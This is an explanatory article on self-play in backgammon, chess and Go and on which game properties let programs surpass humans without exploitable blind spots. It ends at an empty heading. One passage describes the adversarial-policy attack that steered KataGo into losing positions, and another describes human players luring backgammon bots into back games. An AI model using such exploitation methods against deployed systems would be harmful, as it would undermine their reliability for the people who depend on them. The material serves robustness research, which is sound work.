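# Which properties of an environment let self-play surpass humans without hidden blind spots

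## Self-play, superhuman strength and what counts as a blind spot

Self-play trains a program to play a game by pitting it against current or past copies of itself. The program needs the rules and a way to tell who has won, but no human games to copy. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions rather than from worked examples. Self-play has produced players stronger than the best humans at backgammon, chess, Go and poker.

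Some of these players also lose to tricks that an amateur would see through. The best-known case is KataGo, a free Go program that beats top professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into losing a large ring of connected stones, although amateurs could beat that opponent themselves. Such a blind spot is a class of situations that a strong player misjudges badly and that an opponent can bring about on purpose. The question is which properties of an environment (a game's rules, plus the opponents that training supplies) let self-play surpass humans without leaving hidden blind spots.

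### The self-play loop

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, is the standard example of self-play, and KataGo trains in much the same way. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the policy network assigns a probability to each possible move and the value network estimates the final result, though in AlphaZero the two share most of their layers. The tree search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and "visits" are the number of positions it examines per move. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the network to a player's intuition and the search to playing out lines in one's head.

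*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes roughly the following loop.

1. The network starts with random settings, so the first games are close to random. Before each move the program runs a search, which favours moves that the policy network rates highly, that have led to good value estimates so far, and that have had few visits. The program then picks a move according to how many visits each one received. It does this for both sides.
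2. When the game ends, the rules fix its result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The program records each position along with that result and with π, the search's distribution of visits over the possible moves.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its estimate v comes closer to z and its move probabilities p come closer to π. In symbols, it lowers the quantity (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖², where the last term penalises large values of the network's parameters θ.
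4. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the stored games as a queue in which newer, slightly better games replace older ones. The games improve because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the policy network would propose unaided. The network learns to propose those moves directly, so the next search starts with better proposals. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the program always faces an opponent at its own level. Gleave and colleagues point out that a beginner who played only world champions would learn far less.

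This was enough for AlphaZero to overtake the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The fully trained version played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game.

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search in this loop improves on the policy only if the value estimates it relies on are accurate enough. If the value network is badly wrong about a whole class of positions, the search can pick bad moves there, and the policy network will then learn to imitate them. The outside correction comes from the final result, which is available only once per game, while the search produces a set of move probabilities every turn. Games also begin from the normal starting position, so a class of positions gets corrected only if two copies of the program reach it through their own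 moves.

### Best responses and exploitability

Game theory offers a way to measure how good a player is without reference to any particular set of opponents. The most relevant games here are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response to a fixed opponent is a strategy that scores highest against that opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can expect at least a certain score, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee, as the amount that a best response wins against it beyond the value of the game.

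Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to analyze by hand. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a draw scores 0, and a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%.

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Opponent's average gain per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

Always playing paper is the best response to the 50/30/20 player, and it earns an average of 0.3 per round. The value of the game is 0 because the rules are the same for both players, so the 50/30/20 player's exploitability is 0.3. The equilibrium strategy plays each option a third of the time and has an exploitability of 0.

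Two things about this example carry over to much bigger games. First, an even record in self-play doesn't reveal the average of 0.3 per round that the 50/30/20 player loses to constant paper. Against a copy of itself, the player averages 0, just as a perfect player would against its own copy. Second, a player can exploit a strong opponent without being strong itself. Constant paper exploits the 50/30/20 player but loses every round to constant scissors.

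Rock-paper-scissors also has a property that *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls non-transitivity: paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats paper. A learner that always switched to the best response to its latest copy would cycle through the three moves forever. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably reach an equilibrium, but how much of that safety carries over to practical versions is a large part of the dispute.

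Computing exploitability exactly requires a pass through the whole game tree. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) reports that this is barely feasible for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers can instead train an adversarial policy, a player whose only purpose is to beat one fixed opponent, the victim, using legal moves. The amount the adversary wins is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If the adversary finds no weakness, the victim may have none, or the search may have been too weak.

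Even an exact exploitability figure would distinguish poorly between strong and weak players in chess or Go. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both are maximally exploitable, though the first is obviously the better player. They therefore propose measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit.

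### Three meanings of surpassing humans

"Surpassing humans" can mean beating the best humans in normal matches, making no blunder that a human would avoid, or being hard to exploit. KataGo performs very differently by these three standards.

In normal matches its superiority is not in serious doubt. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of the version they attacked on the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into expected scores. With a modest search it came out at about 4500, over 600 points above the top human, and a gap of 600 points corresponds to winning roughly 97% of games. (The estimate is an extrapolation, and it assumes that strength is transitive.)

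A match in July 2026 is further evidence of KataGo's strength, because Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, needs a handicap to have a good chance against it. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, as 천 reported in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026). But he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move.

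Avoiding blunders that humans would not make is a different standard. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, call it human robustness, and the full version of the paper (2024) defines it using a hypothetical all-knowing observer. At any point in a game, the observer may ask a person of ordinary skill to take over some of the program's decisions. The program is human-robust if there is no point at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The definition includes the observer because a person who had to choose when to step in would need to foresee the program's failures. The word "intentionally" excludes cases where beginners escape a trap only through a bad habit, such as wasting moves on stones that are already dead.

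The definition has to be relative to a set of opponents, because one can always imagine an opponent that resigns as soon as it detects a human player, and no program would pass if the set included it. Even when the set contained only ordinary trained adversaries, none of the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested passed, since an amateur could make the right defensive moves almost every time.

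Tseng and colleagues use two measures of how hard a system is to exploit. Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the victim at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move than the victim. It can be expressed as a fraction of the computation used to train the victim. For a win rate of 50%, that fraction can never exceed 1, because anyone could repeat the victim's training and break even against it. Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which the victim's results improve when it gets more time to search. Training Wang and colleagues' adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and an earlier snapshot, at 7.6%, already won 94% of its games. That is a lot of computation for a hobbyist, but much less than it should take to beat a player of KataGo's general strength.

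Even the researchers who found the flaw have varied in whether they call a program with this record superhuman. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an earlier workshop paper by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, described its victim as "near-superhuman" at best. The 2023 paper tested the attack against far more search and put "superhuman" in its title. Stuart Russell, a co-author of both, nevertheless told the *Financial Times* that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". He was commenting on a 15-game series in which another co-author, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, beat a top Go program 14 to 1. Gary Marcus quotes the remark with approval in *David beats Go-liath*.

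The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes the sceptical position. The best objection in the replies is that a training algorithm found the trick by playing about a million games against frozen copies of the victim, and Pelrine then learned it from the result rather than finding it by studying Go. The poster answered that chess players prepare with computers all the time and nobody says that the computer won the game. The poster also doubted that any such preparation would let a weak player beat Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. The objector replied that if the player could query a perfect simulator of Carlsen millions of times, it would be borderline whose victory it was.

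Nobody can settle this last point by experiment, because no frozen copy of a human champion exists to train against. Nobody disputes the facts about KataGo, so the remaining question is whether "superhuman" should mean match strength or robustness. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reports two compromises. Adam Gleave, who led the work on the attacks, now says "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Wu's wording fits the evidence well because it separates match strength from robustness.

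### Why ratings hide rare errors

A program can be hundreds of rating points above every human and still have a weakness that amateurs can exploit, because fixing an error that rarely occurs in self-play barely changes the program's results there. Suppose that a program makes a certain losing error in one self-play game in 100,000. Fixing the error would save at most one game in 100,000, so the repaired program would score at most 50.001% against the old one, a gain of less than a hundredth of an Elo point. It would take a match of about ten billion games to distinguish that gain from luck at the usual standard of statistical significance.

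KataGo's training up to the version that Wang and colleagues attacked used about 56.6 million self-play games. A hypothetical error that occurs in one game in 100,000 would have appeared in about 566 of them, a tiny share of the results from which the network learns. Both players in those games are copies with the same misjudgement, so when one makes the error, the other may fail to exploit it.

If an opponent steers towards the error and brings it about in 90% of games, while winning only 1% of the rest, its overall win rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 90.1%. If it succeeds in steering only half of the games, it still wins 50.5%. The program is the same as before, but the new opponent has raised the frequency of the error from one game in 100,000 to half of them or more.

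This works because a position's frequency in self-play measures how often two copies of the player choose to reach it, which may have little to do with how hard it is to reach. An opponent makes half of the moves and may play some that look bad. But rarity protects a player when it comes from luck that nobody controls. If the error required a deal of the cards that comes up once in 100,000 hands, no opponent could profit from it more often than that.

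Ratings fail in a second way, because they put every player on a single scale. Based on its 97% win rate against KataGo alone, the adversary would be rated about 600 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human, but amateurs beat it. KataGo beats those same amateurs, so no set of three ratings can put the adversary, KataGo and the amateurs in an order that matches all three results.

### Five explanations

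Researchers have proposed, or their results suggest, five reasons why some environments yield sound play and others leave gaps.

- Chance: dice or other random events push the learner into varied positions that it would not have chosen, so it explores without having to try.
- The shape of the game: Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that circles of strategies become fewer towards the top of the skill range, which would mean that a strong enough player beats nearly everyone below it.
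- Coverage: blind spots lie in the positions that an opponent could force but that self-play seldom visits, so what counts is how much of the opponent's reach training takes in.
- The network: some patterns are hard for a given kind of neural network to learn, and the program settles on a shortcut that works almost everywhere.
- The training target: a method that aims at an equilibrium, as regret minimisation does in poker, drives exploitability down directly, whereas learning to beat one's latest copy need not.

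These explanations can all be true at once, but they imply different fixes. Adding the missing positions to training should close the gap if the cause is poor coverage, but even a large number of them could have little effect if the cause is the network.

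## Backgammon and the view that dice explore on the learner's behalf

The view that dice rolls provide some of the exploration a learner needs comes from backgammon, where a self-taught program first played nearly as well as the best humans.

In backgammon, two players race fifteen checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 spaces, called points. A roll of two dice determines how far they can move each turn, and the first player to take all their checkers off the end wins. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker "hits" it, and it has to start again from the far end. A win counts double, as a gammon, if the loser has not taken any checkers off. Players can also use the doubling cube to offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or concede the current stake.

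### How TD-Gammon learned

Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a small neural network that takes in a board position and estimates each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon. To choose a move, the program rated every position it could reach with its roll and took the one with the best expected result. It played both sides this way, starting from random weights (the network's adjustable numbers).

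The learning rule, temporal-difference learning, uses each estimate to correct the ones before it. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning, and then 60% one move later. The later estimate reflects more of the game, so training moves the earlier one towards it. In symbols, the change in the weights w after move t is

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t.

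Here Yₖ is the network's estimate at move k, ∇Yₖ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that estimate, and α sets the size of the step. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. With λ = 0.5, for example, the estimate from three moves earlier counts for one eighth as much as the latest one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. AlphaZero trains its estimate of every position directly on the final result, whereas in TD-Gammon much of the information about the result reaches earlier positions through the chain of estimates.

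The network played very badly at first, and its games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. But within a few thousand games it learned basic tactics, such as hitting enemy checkers and protecting its own. After 200,000 games, the best network that received only the raw board matched Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. Both played at a strong intermediate level, well below the top players.

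TD-Gammon's famous results needed more than self-play. Every version from 1.0 on also used features that Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon, and version 2.0 added a shallow search.

| Version | Help beyond the raw board | Opponents | Games | Net result for TD-Gammon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (1991) | Hand-made features | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 points |
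| 2.0 (1992) | Hand-made features, search | Several top players | 38 | −7 points |
| 2.1 | Hand-made features, search | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 point |

These samples are tiny for a game with so much luck, so the experts' analysis of individual moves is probably better evidence. Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, one of the top-ranked players, thought its positional judgement was far better than his own, though he could still outplay it in some technical positions that reward calculation. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) later rated the program with a shallow search above the best humans.

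Later work shows that the hand-made features were not essential. In *PureTD*, Strehl (2026) trained a network with 563,000 parameters on about 250 million self-play games, using a raw board description much like Tesauro's. Without any look-ahead, it scored 0.80 on the standard performance rating, which is 500 times the average loss per decision, so lower is better. Players generally regard anything below about 2 as superhuman, and only two living players hold the title that requires 2.5 or less. The developers of three other strong programs from 2026 also tried pure self-play first, but their programs stalled well below the level they later reached by learning from an existing program. The developers may have stopped too early, since Strehl's network also went through long plateaus before improving again.

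### Why the game might deserve the credit

Tesauro himself argued that dice explore on the learner's behalf. In a game without chance, two copies of a program might keep playing through the same narrow range of positions. They could then settle on a terrible strategy that works only because neither copy challenges it. Researchers had already seen self-play fail this way in checkers and Go. Dice lead the players into more varied positions. Strehl's experience fits this argument, because deliberate exploration added little to PureTD's training.

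Tesauro thought that dice helped in two other ways. Together with the rule that checkers only move forward unless an opponent hits them, dice bring even random games to an end, so the learner always gets a result. Dice also make the true value of a position change smoothly, so a small change on the board usually shifts the chance of winning only a little. In chess, a small change can turn a win into a loss, which is presumably harder for a network to learn.

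Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair gave the game even more credit. They reasoned that if backgammon itself made self-play work, a much cruder learning rule should also succeed. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), they started with a network whose 3,980 weights were all zero and used hill-climbing.

1. Add random noise to the weights of the current champion to create a challenger.
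2. Play the two against each other in pairs of games. Both games of a pair use the same dice rolls with the order of play reversed, so that some of the luck cancels out.
3. If the challenger wins enough games (3 out of 4 at first, and up to 7 out of 8 later), move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

This method doesn't estimate either player's chances of winning or try to work out which moves won the game. After 100,000 rounds, the champion still won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best result was about 45%. In ten repeat runs with the same schedule for raising the number of required wins, only one network became competitive, but all ten did once Pollack and Blair tied the schedule to how often challengers succeeded.

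They also tried training against fixed opponents. The program soon had little left to learn from a weak opponent, and it lost to a strong one so often that it learned very slowly at first. Self-play did better than either because it kept the chance of winning near 50%.

Pollack and Blair explain why backgammon suits self-play by describing learning as a game between a teacher, who tries to expose weaknesses, and a student, who tries to avoid correction. In self-play the program plays both roles, and it can reach equilibria in which it stops improving, which Pollack and Blair call "mediocre stable states". For example, two copies might draw every game, stick to one style of play, or take turns throwing games to each other.

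Backgammon makes them hard to sustain. Draws are impossible, and dice make it hard for either player to confine the game to one style. The lead also changes hands often. Pollack and Blair measured this by taking positions from their network's own games and playing each one out 200 times with different dice. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%. Almost every move therefore has consequences the learner can learn from, and an attempt to throw the game may fail. Monopoly also has dice, but an early lead tends to grow, so Pollack and Blair think randomness alone is not enough.

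In *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* (1997), Blair and Pollack explain more exactly how self-play gets stuck. Suppose the positions of a game fall into two regions, X and Y. If players tend to enter X, skill in X is rewarded, so training improves their play there. That gives them more reason to enter X, and Y gradually drops out of training. An outsider who takes the game into Y then meets a much weaker player.

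They suggest that four features prevent this, based on backgammon and a simulated contest in which virtual creatures evolve to fight over a cube.

- Stochasticity: chance events such as dice rolls take play into more of the game.
- Ergodicity: almost any position can follow from any other, so no single decisive move shuts off a region for good.
- Continuity: there is no sharp border at which a growing skill would stop. This one comes from the simulated physics of the creatures' world.
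- A broad spectrum of opportunity: the learner can improve at several things independently, such as blocking and racing.

This is a hypothesis drawn from a few successes. Ergodicity in particular guarantees less than it seems to, because two sensible players may almost never visit a region they could reach.

Tesauro objected to the claim about the learning rule. Pollack and Blair believed their network was about as good as his early ones, but they had not been able to compare them directly. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) therefore ran his old networks against Pubeval. The one with as many hidden units (internal nodes) as theirs won 55.7% of its games. He estimated the gap between the two networks at 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

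He also repeated the hill-climbing experiment and got no further than 41%. The weights had stayed so small that the network was in effect a linear function, which values each checker by its location regardless of the rest of the board. Unlike temporal-difference learning, hill-climbing had apparently not found patterns that depend on where the checkers are relative to each other.

Tesauro's comparison convincingly shows that Pollack and Blair went too far in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996) when they called temporal-difference learning "non-essential". Their broader claim that backgammon suits self-play unusually well still holds, and Tesauro had argued much the same in 1995. He had also pointed out that a linear function plays backgammon better than a typical beginner, and he doubted that this would be true of chess or Go. If he was right, part of backgammon's advantage does not come from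 exploration.

Neither side measured exploitability. A win rate against Pubeval can show that self-play got past mediocre play, but not whether a region like Y remains.

### Positions that strong programs misplay

GNU Backgammon, a free program, and eXtreme Gammon (XG), the commercial program that players commonly use to judge their moves, are stronger than the best humans in normal play, but they have well-known weaknesses. In the forum thread *AlphaZero* (2017), Timothy Chow, a mathematician who has been posting examples for years, lists three kinds of position that the programs still handle poorly.

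- Superbackgames. In a back game, a player holds points deep in the opponent's home area (the last six points of the opponent's route) and waits for a late chance to hit. A superbackgame is an extreme version in which nearly all of the player's checkers are back there.
- Complicated containment. A player tries to trap the opponent's last one or two checkers with forces that are scattered around the board.
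- Prime-rolling. A prime is a wall of six blocked points in a row, which a checker cannot jump because no die shows more than six. The player has to move the whole wall around the board, from back to front, without letting the trapped checker escape.

*Positions that the bots screw up* (Chow, 2012) started a discussion of a prime-rolling position from a book by Robertie. Chow misremembered the details, and another forum member supplied the original. It is White's turn, with fourteen White checkers on the last three points before the exit and one straggler. Black has all fifteen checkers on the five points directly in front of that straggler.

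White escapes with any six, which appears in 11 of the 36 possible rolls (30.6%), and then almost always wins a gammon because Black's checkers are still far from home. On the other 25 rolls the straggler stays put, and Black tries to keep it trapped while moving the blockade around the board. Robertie judges that Black should then double and White should concede.

That verdict puts a rough limit on White's chances. If White concedes, White loses one stake. If White accepts, the game is played for two stakes, and White's average result is 2p − 2(1 − p), where p is White's probability of winning. That is better than losing one stake only if p is above 25%. If we leave aside gammons and later doubles, Robertie must therefore think that White wins at most 25% of the games in which the first roll isn't a six. White's total chance would be at most 11/36 + (25/36 × 0.25), or about 48%.

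XG put White's chance of winning at 78%. This figure came from a rollout, in which the program played the position to the end against itself 1,296 times and counted the results. For the figure to be right, White would have to win 69% of the games that begin without a six. A rollout is usually more reliable than a single evaluation, but here XG had to roll the prime for Black, so its mistakes in doing that would have inflated White's score.

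A forum member called Walt tested this by playing about 40 games against XG from the position after White has missed. He took each side about equally often and won roughly two thirds of the games from each. If he and XG played the position equally well, they would be expected to split the games about evenly, and Walt would win 27 or more of the 40 only about 2% of the time. The experiment was very informal, and Walt admitted that he played fast while drinking wine. He also found prime-rolling harder than he had expected and began to doubt Robertie's verdict. The correct value of the position is therefore uncertain, but XG seems to play it worse than a hobbyist does.

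Chow's other example came from a real game between two of his friends. In a slightly altered version of the position, XG gave one side a 91.76% chance of winning at one search depth and 53.04% when it searched one step deeper.

### Whether newer programs have closed the gap

Programs from 2026 are stronger overall, but there is little sign that they have solved these positions. BGBlitz (2026) gives average performance ratings of 0.29 to 0.42 for its new network, depending on search depth, and reports no results for superbackgames. In PureTD's matches against other engines, Strehl found that games occasionally reached a complicated back game that neither program could evaluate properly, and both sides kept doubling until the stakes were out of control. Three other new programs were trained on GNU Backgammon's evaluations or rollouts, so they may well have inherited its misjudgements.

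Low error ratings can't settle the question. Strehl's ratings, for instance, compare each move with XG's evaluation, so if a program played superbackgames better than XG, its better moves would count as errors. The test games are also played between programs, and *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?*, a summary of comparisons by Michael Depreli, warns that people may play more back games than programs do.

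These errors mean that the dice argument needs some qualification. Dice determine which moves are available, but the players still choose among them. A superbackgame usually arises only after one player has been repeatedly careless or unlucky, and a strong program avoids most of the choices that lead there. Self-play would then contain few such games, however much the dice varied everything else. This coverage explanation matches Blair and Pollack's description of a neglected region.

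Some of the evidence points to the networks instead. In a 2020 forum thread, *TD-Gammon, NN, AI, human bias, etc*, Chow proposed a simple test in which one player has a full prime and only needs to roll it home against a single checker. BGBlitz's developer, Frank Berger, tried it and conceded that the program failed. He then found that one of its hand-made inputs detected primes on only part of the board. Chow had also gathered from developers that training a network to roll primes was possible but tended to damage its normal play. That suggests the networks lack capacity, and GNU Backgammon's have only about 30,000 weights each.

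PureTD has a much larger network and no such hand-made inputs, yet it still misplays complicated back games. Poor coverage of these positions in training seems the more likely cause, but nobody can be sure without adding many of them to its training and checking whether the errors go away.

### Whether an opponent can bring the errors about

The errors hardly matter when programs play each other. Strehl saw runaway back games about twice in a million games, although that count excludes any misplayed back games in which the stakes stayed low. Strehl capped each game's result at 128 points, so the runaway games could shift the average by at most 0.00026 points per game, compared with PureTD's lead of 0.085 points per game over GNU Backgammon when neither looked ahead. The purest prime-rolling positions are even rarer, and Berger doubted that Chow's test position had ever occurred in a real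 game.

A hostile opponent could raise these frequencies. By 2005, players on the online server FIBS had found they could do well against a GNU Backgammon bot by deliberately playing back games. Johansen (2005), in *GnuBG faring poorly in back games*, went through two games that one of these players had won for 16 points each. In both games the bot doubled, accepted a redouble, doubled again and accepted another redouble, increasing its own losses each time. Øystein Johansen, one of the program's developers, agreed that it had a weakness. But two selected games against an old version that may have had the wrong settings don't show how often the trick worked.

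Chow considers the errors serious, but he says that back games are uncommon even for players who aim for them. He wasn't sure that anyone could lure a program into the worst positions. A player who wants a back game can leave checkers exposed, but the program must then roll a number that hits them and choose to hit. Dice may therefore give a program two protections that KataGo lacked. They widen the range of positions it trains on, and during play they make it harder for an opponent to reach positions that training missed.

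Chow suggested in 2017 that a future program might play XG many times, discover its weakness in superbackgames and learn to steer towards them. Wang and colleagues later did essentially this to KataGo with an adversarial policy. The same experiment in backgammon would show how much of the programs' apparent safety comes from sound play and how much from dice making it hard for an attacker to steer the game.

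## Chess and the view that strong players fall into a single ranking

Chess has no dice, yet self-play took AlphaZero past the best chess programs of its day, so dice can't be the only way to get enough variety into training. AlphaZero does add some randomness by picking the first 30 moves of each training game partly by chance (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023, *Diversifying AI*). But another explanation for its success is the way the players of a game rank against each other. If strong players nearly always beat weaker ones, a program that keeps beating its latest copy also keeps getting better against everyone else.

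### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues picture all the possible strategies for a game as filling a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's general strength, and width represents how much strategies of that strength beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest among middling players, where an opening may work well against one style and badly against another. It narrows again towards perfect play, where results depend mostly on skill.

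A learner in the wide part can cycle endlessly between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, but there are fewer such cycles at higher skill levels. Czarnecki and colleagues think that search, a suitable network or initial training on human games can place a learner high enough for simple training methods to work.

The proof shows only that the circles exist. If each player can send n bits of information through its moves before the result is settled, the game must contain a circle of at least 2ⁿ strategies. Each strategy has a number, which it spells out in its opening moves. It reads the opponent's number the same way, looks up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and throws the game if it is supposed to lose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one where each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, the order in which the players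 fill their own halves of the board can carry about 1,000 bits, so Go has a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

Nobody would play like this to win, and Czarnecki and colleagues place these strategies in the middle of the spinning top. They hypothesized that circles of strategies that beat one another become rarer above that level, and they tested this by experiment.

### How they measured it

For each of eight small board games, they did roughly the following.

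1. Create about 2,000 simple players. Most look a fixed number of moves ahead, from none to nine, and some of these try to lose. Others use the kind of tree search found in AlphaZero, without a neural network. Random seeds make players of the same type behave differently.
2. Play every pair against each other twice, so that each player goes first once, and remove players with identical results. This leaves around 1,000.
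3. Find an equilibrium of the resulting table, which is a mixture of players that no player in the table beats on average. The players in that mixture form the first cluster.
4. Remove them and repeat until nobody is left.

The order of the clusters gives a ranking, and the size of each cluster shows the amount of circularity at that level. In all eight games, which included Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, the clusters were largest in the middle and small at the top. Results from 900 versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, had a similar shape, though Czarnecki and colleagues caution that this partly reflects how DeepMind trained those versions.

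Some games did not fit the spinning top. In Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as the players got stronger. A three-card version of poker looked similar. The spinning top therefore describes only some games at best, and hidden information may be one reason it doesn't describe others.

The board-game results support a single ranking in chess less than they may seem to. A player that looks nine moves ahead plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, and nothing can beat a perfect player, so cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must become rarer among the strongest players of such a game. Chess programs are far from perfect play. The sample also included no players trained to beat a particular opponent, and those are the players that matter for finding blind spots.

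Zahavy and colleagues cite some evidence from chess itself, an analysis by Sanjaya and colleagues of more than a billion human games. It found a spinning-top shape, with the most variety at a rating of about 1600, well below master level. But those games were also between people trying to play well in general.

### Separating the ranking from the circles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the results of any symmetric two-player zero-sum game split into a ranking part and a circular part. Let φ(v, w) be player v's average result against player w. If f(v) is v's average result against the whole population, then

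φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w).

The difference in brackets is the result predicted from the two players' ratings, and c(v, w) is the circular part, which the ratings don't explain. Each player's circular parts add up to zero, so a player who does better than predicted against one opponent must do worse than predicted against others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that a given population has only one such split.

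Suppose three invented players, Strong, Medium and Weak, play each other, and we score each pairing by wins minus losses per 100 games. Strong beats Medium by 40, Medium beats Weak by 40, and Strong beats Weak by 80. If each player's rating is its average result against all three players, counting its result against itself as 0, the ratings are +40, 0 and −40. The differences between these ratings match every result exactly, so the circular part is zero.

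Now add a fourth player, Specialist, trained only to beat Strong.

| | Against Strong | Against Medium | Against Weak | Against Specialist | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 0 | +40 | +80 | −80 | +10 |
| Medium | −40 | 0 | +40 | +80 | +20 |
| Weak | −80 | −40 | 0 | +80 | −10 |
| Specialist | +80 | −80 | −80 | 0 | −20 |

The ratings now predict that Strong will beat Specialist by 30. Strong loses by 80, so the circular part of that result is −110. The circular parts of Strong's results against Medium and Weak are +50 and +60, so the three sum to zero. Medium is now rated above Strong, although Strong still beats it.

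No one could have predicted this from the first three players' results. Anyone who had watched Specialist play only Medium and Weak would have dismissed it as the worst of the four. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player that appears dominated may belong to a circle that testers have only partly observed.

Adding Specialist also expands the top cluster from one player to three. Strong was alone there before, but the new equilibrium uses Strong 40% of the time, Medium 40% and Specialist 20%. Weak is in the cluster below, even though it beats Specialist easily. The apparent size of the top cluster therefore depends on whether anyone has tried to build a specialist.

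### AlphaZero and the engines of 2026

AlphaZero won 28 games of its 2017 match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Silver and colleagues report that it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied much more on its network to choose which lines to examine. But Zahavy and colleagues report that AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo points weaker if it plays the moves its policy network prefers without searching.

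The free program Leela Chess Zero carried on AlphaZero's approach. In 2022 its developers switched to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Matovic (2024), in *Lc0 Blog Post*, quotes their estimate that their best transformer is nearly 300 Elo points stronger than their best older network when neither uses search.

Stockfish has nevertheless regained the lead. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), it beat Leela by 36 wins to 21, with 43 draws, a gap of about 50 Elo points (*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). In the next final, in April 2026, it beat a newer engine called Reckless 59–41. This was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

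Stockfish, though, is only partly a product of self-play. Its developers trained the neural network in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network. Much of its evaluation therefore comes indirectly from Leela's self-play, and it may have inherited some of Leela's mistakes.

Twelve titles in a row are what we would expect if the top engines had a fairly stable ranking. There is one small hint of a circle. Reckless qualified for the 2026 final ahead of Leela, but a forum member pointed out that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the qualifying league. Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, replied that the league has too few games for that score to count. Blass also listed Leela's scores in the six previous finals. Leela lost them all, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, but even its lowest score was slightly better than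 Reckless's 41. Leela may therefore be a slightly harder opponent for Stockfish than its overall strength suggests, but the engines changed from season to season and the differences are small.

A training experiment supports this view more directly. Zahavy and colleagues trained groups of AlphaZero players with six different rules for choosing opponents, some designed to break circles. None of the rules was clearly better than plain self-play. The researchers suggest this may be because chess players fall into a single ranking.

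### Why errors may do little damage in chess

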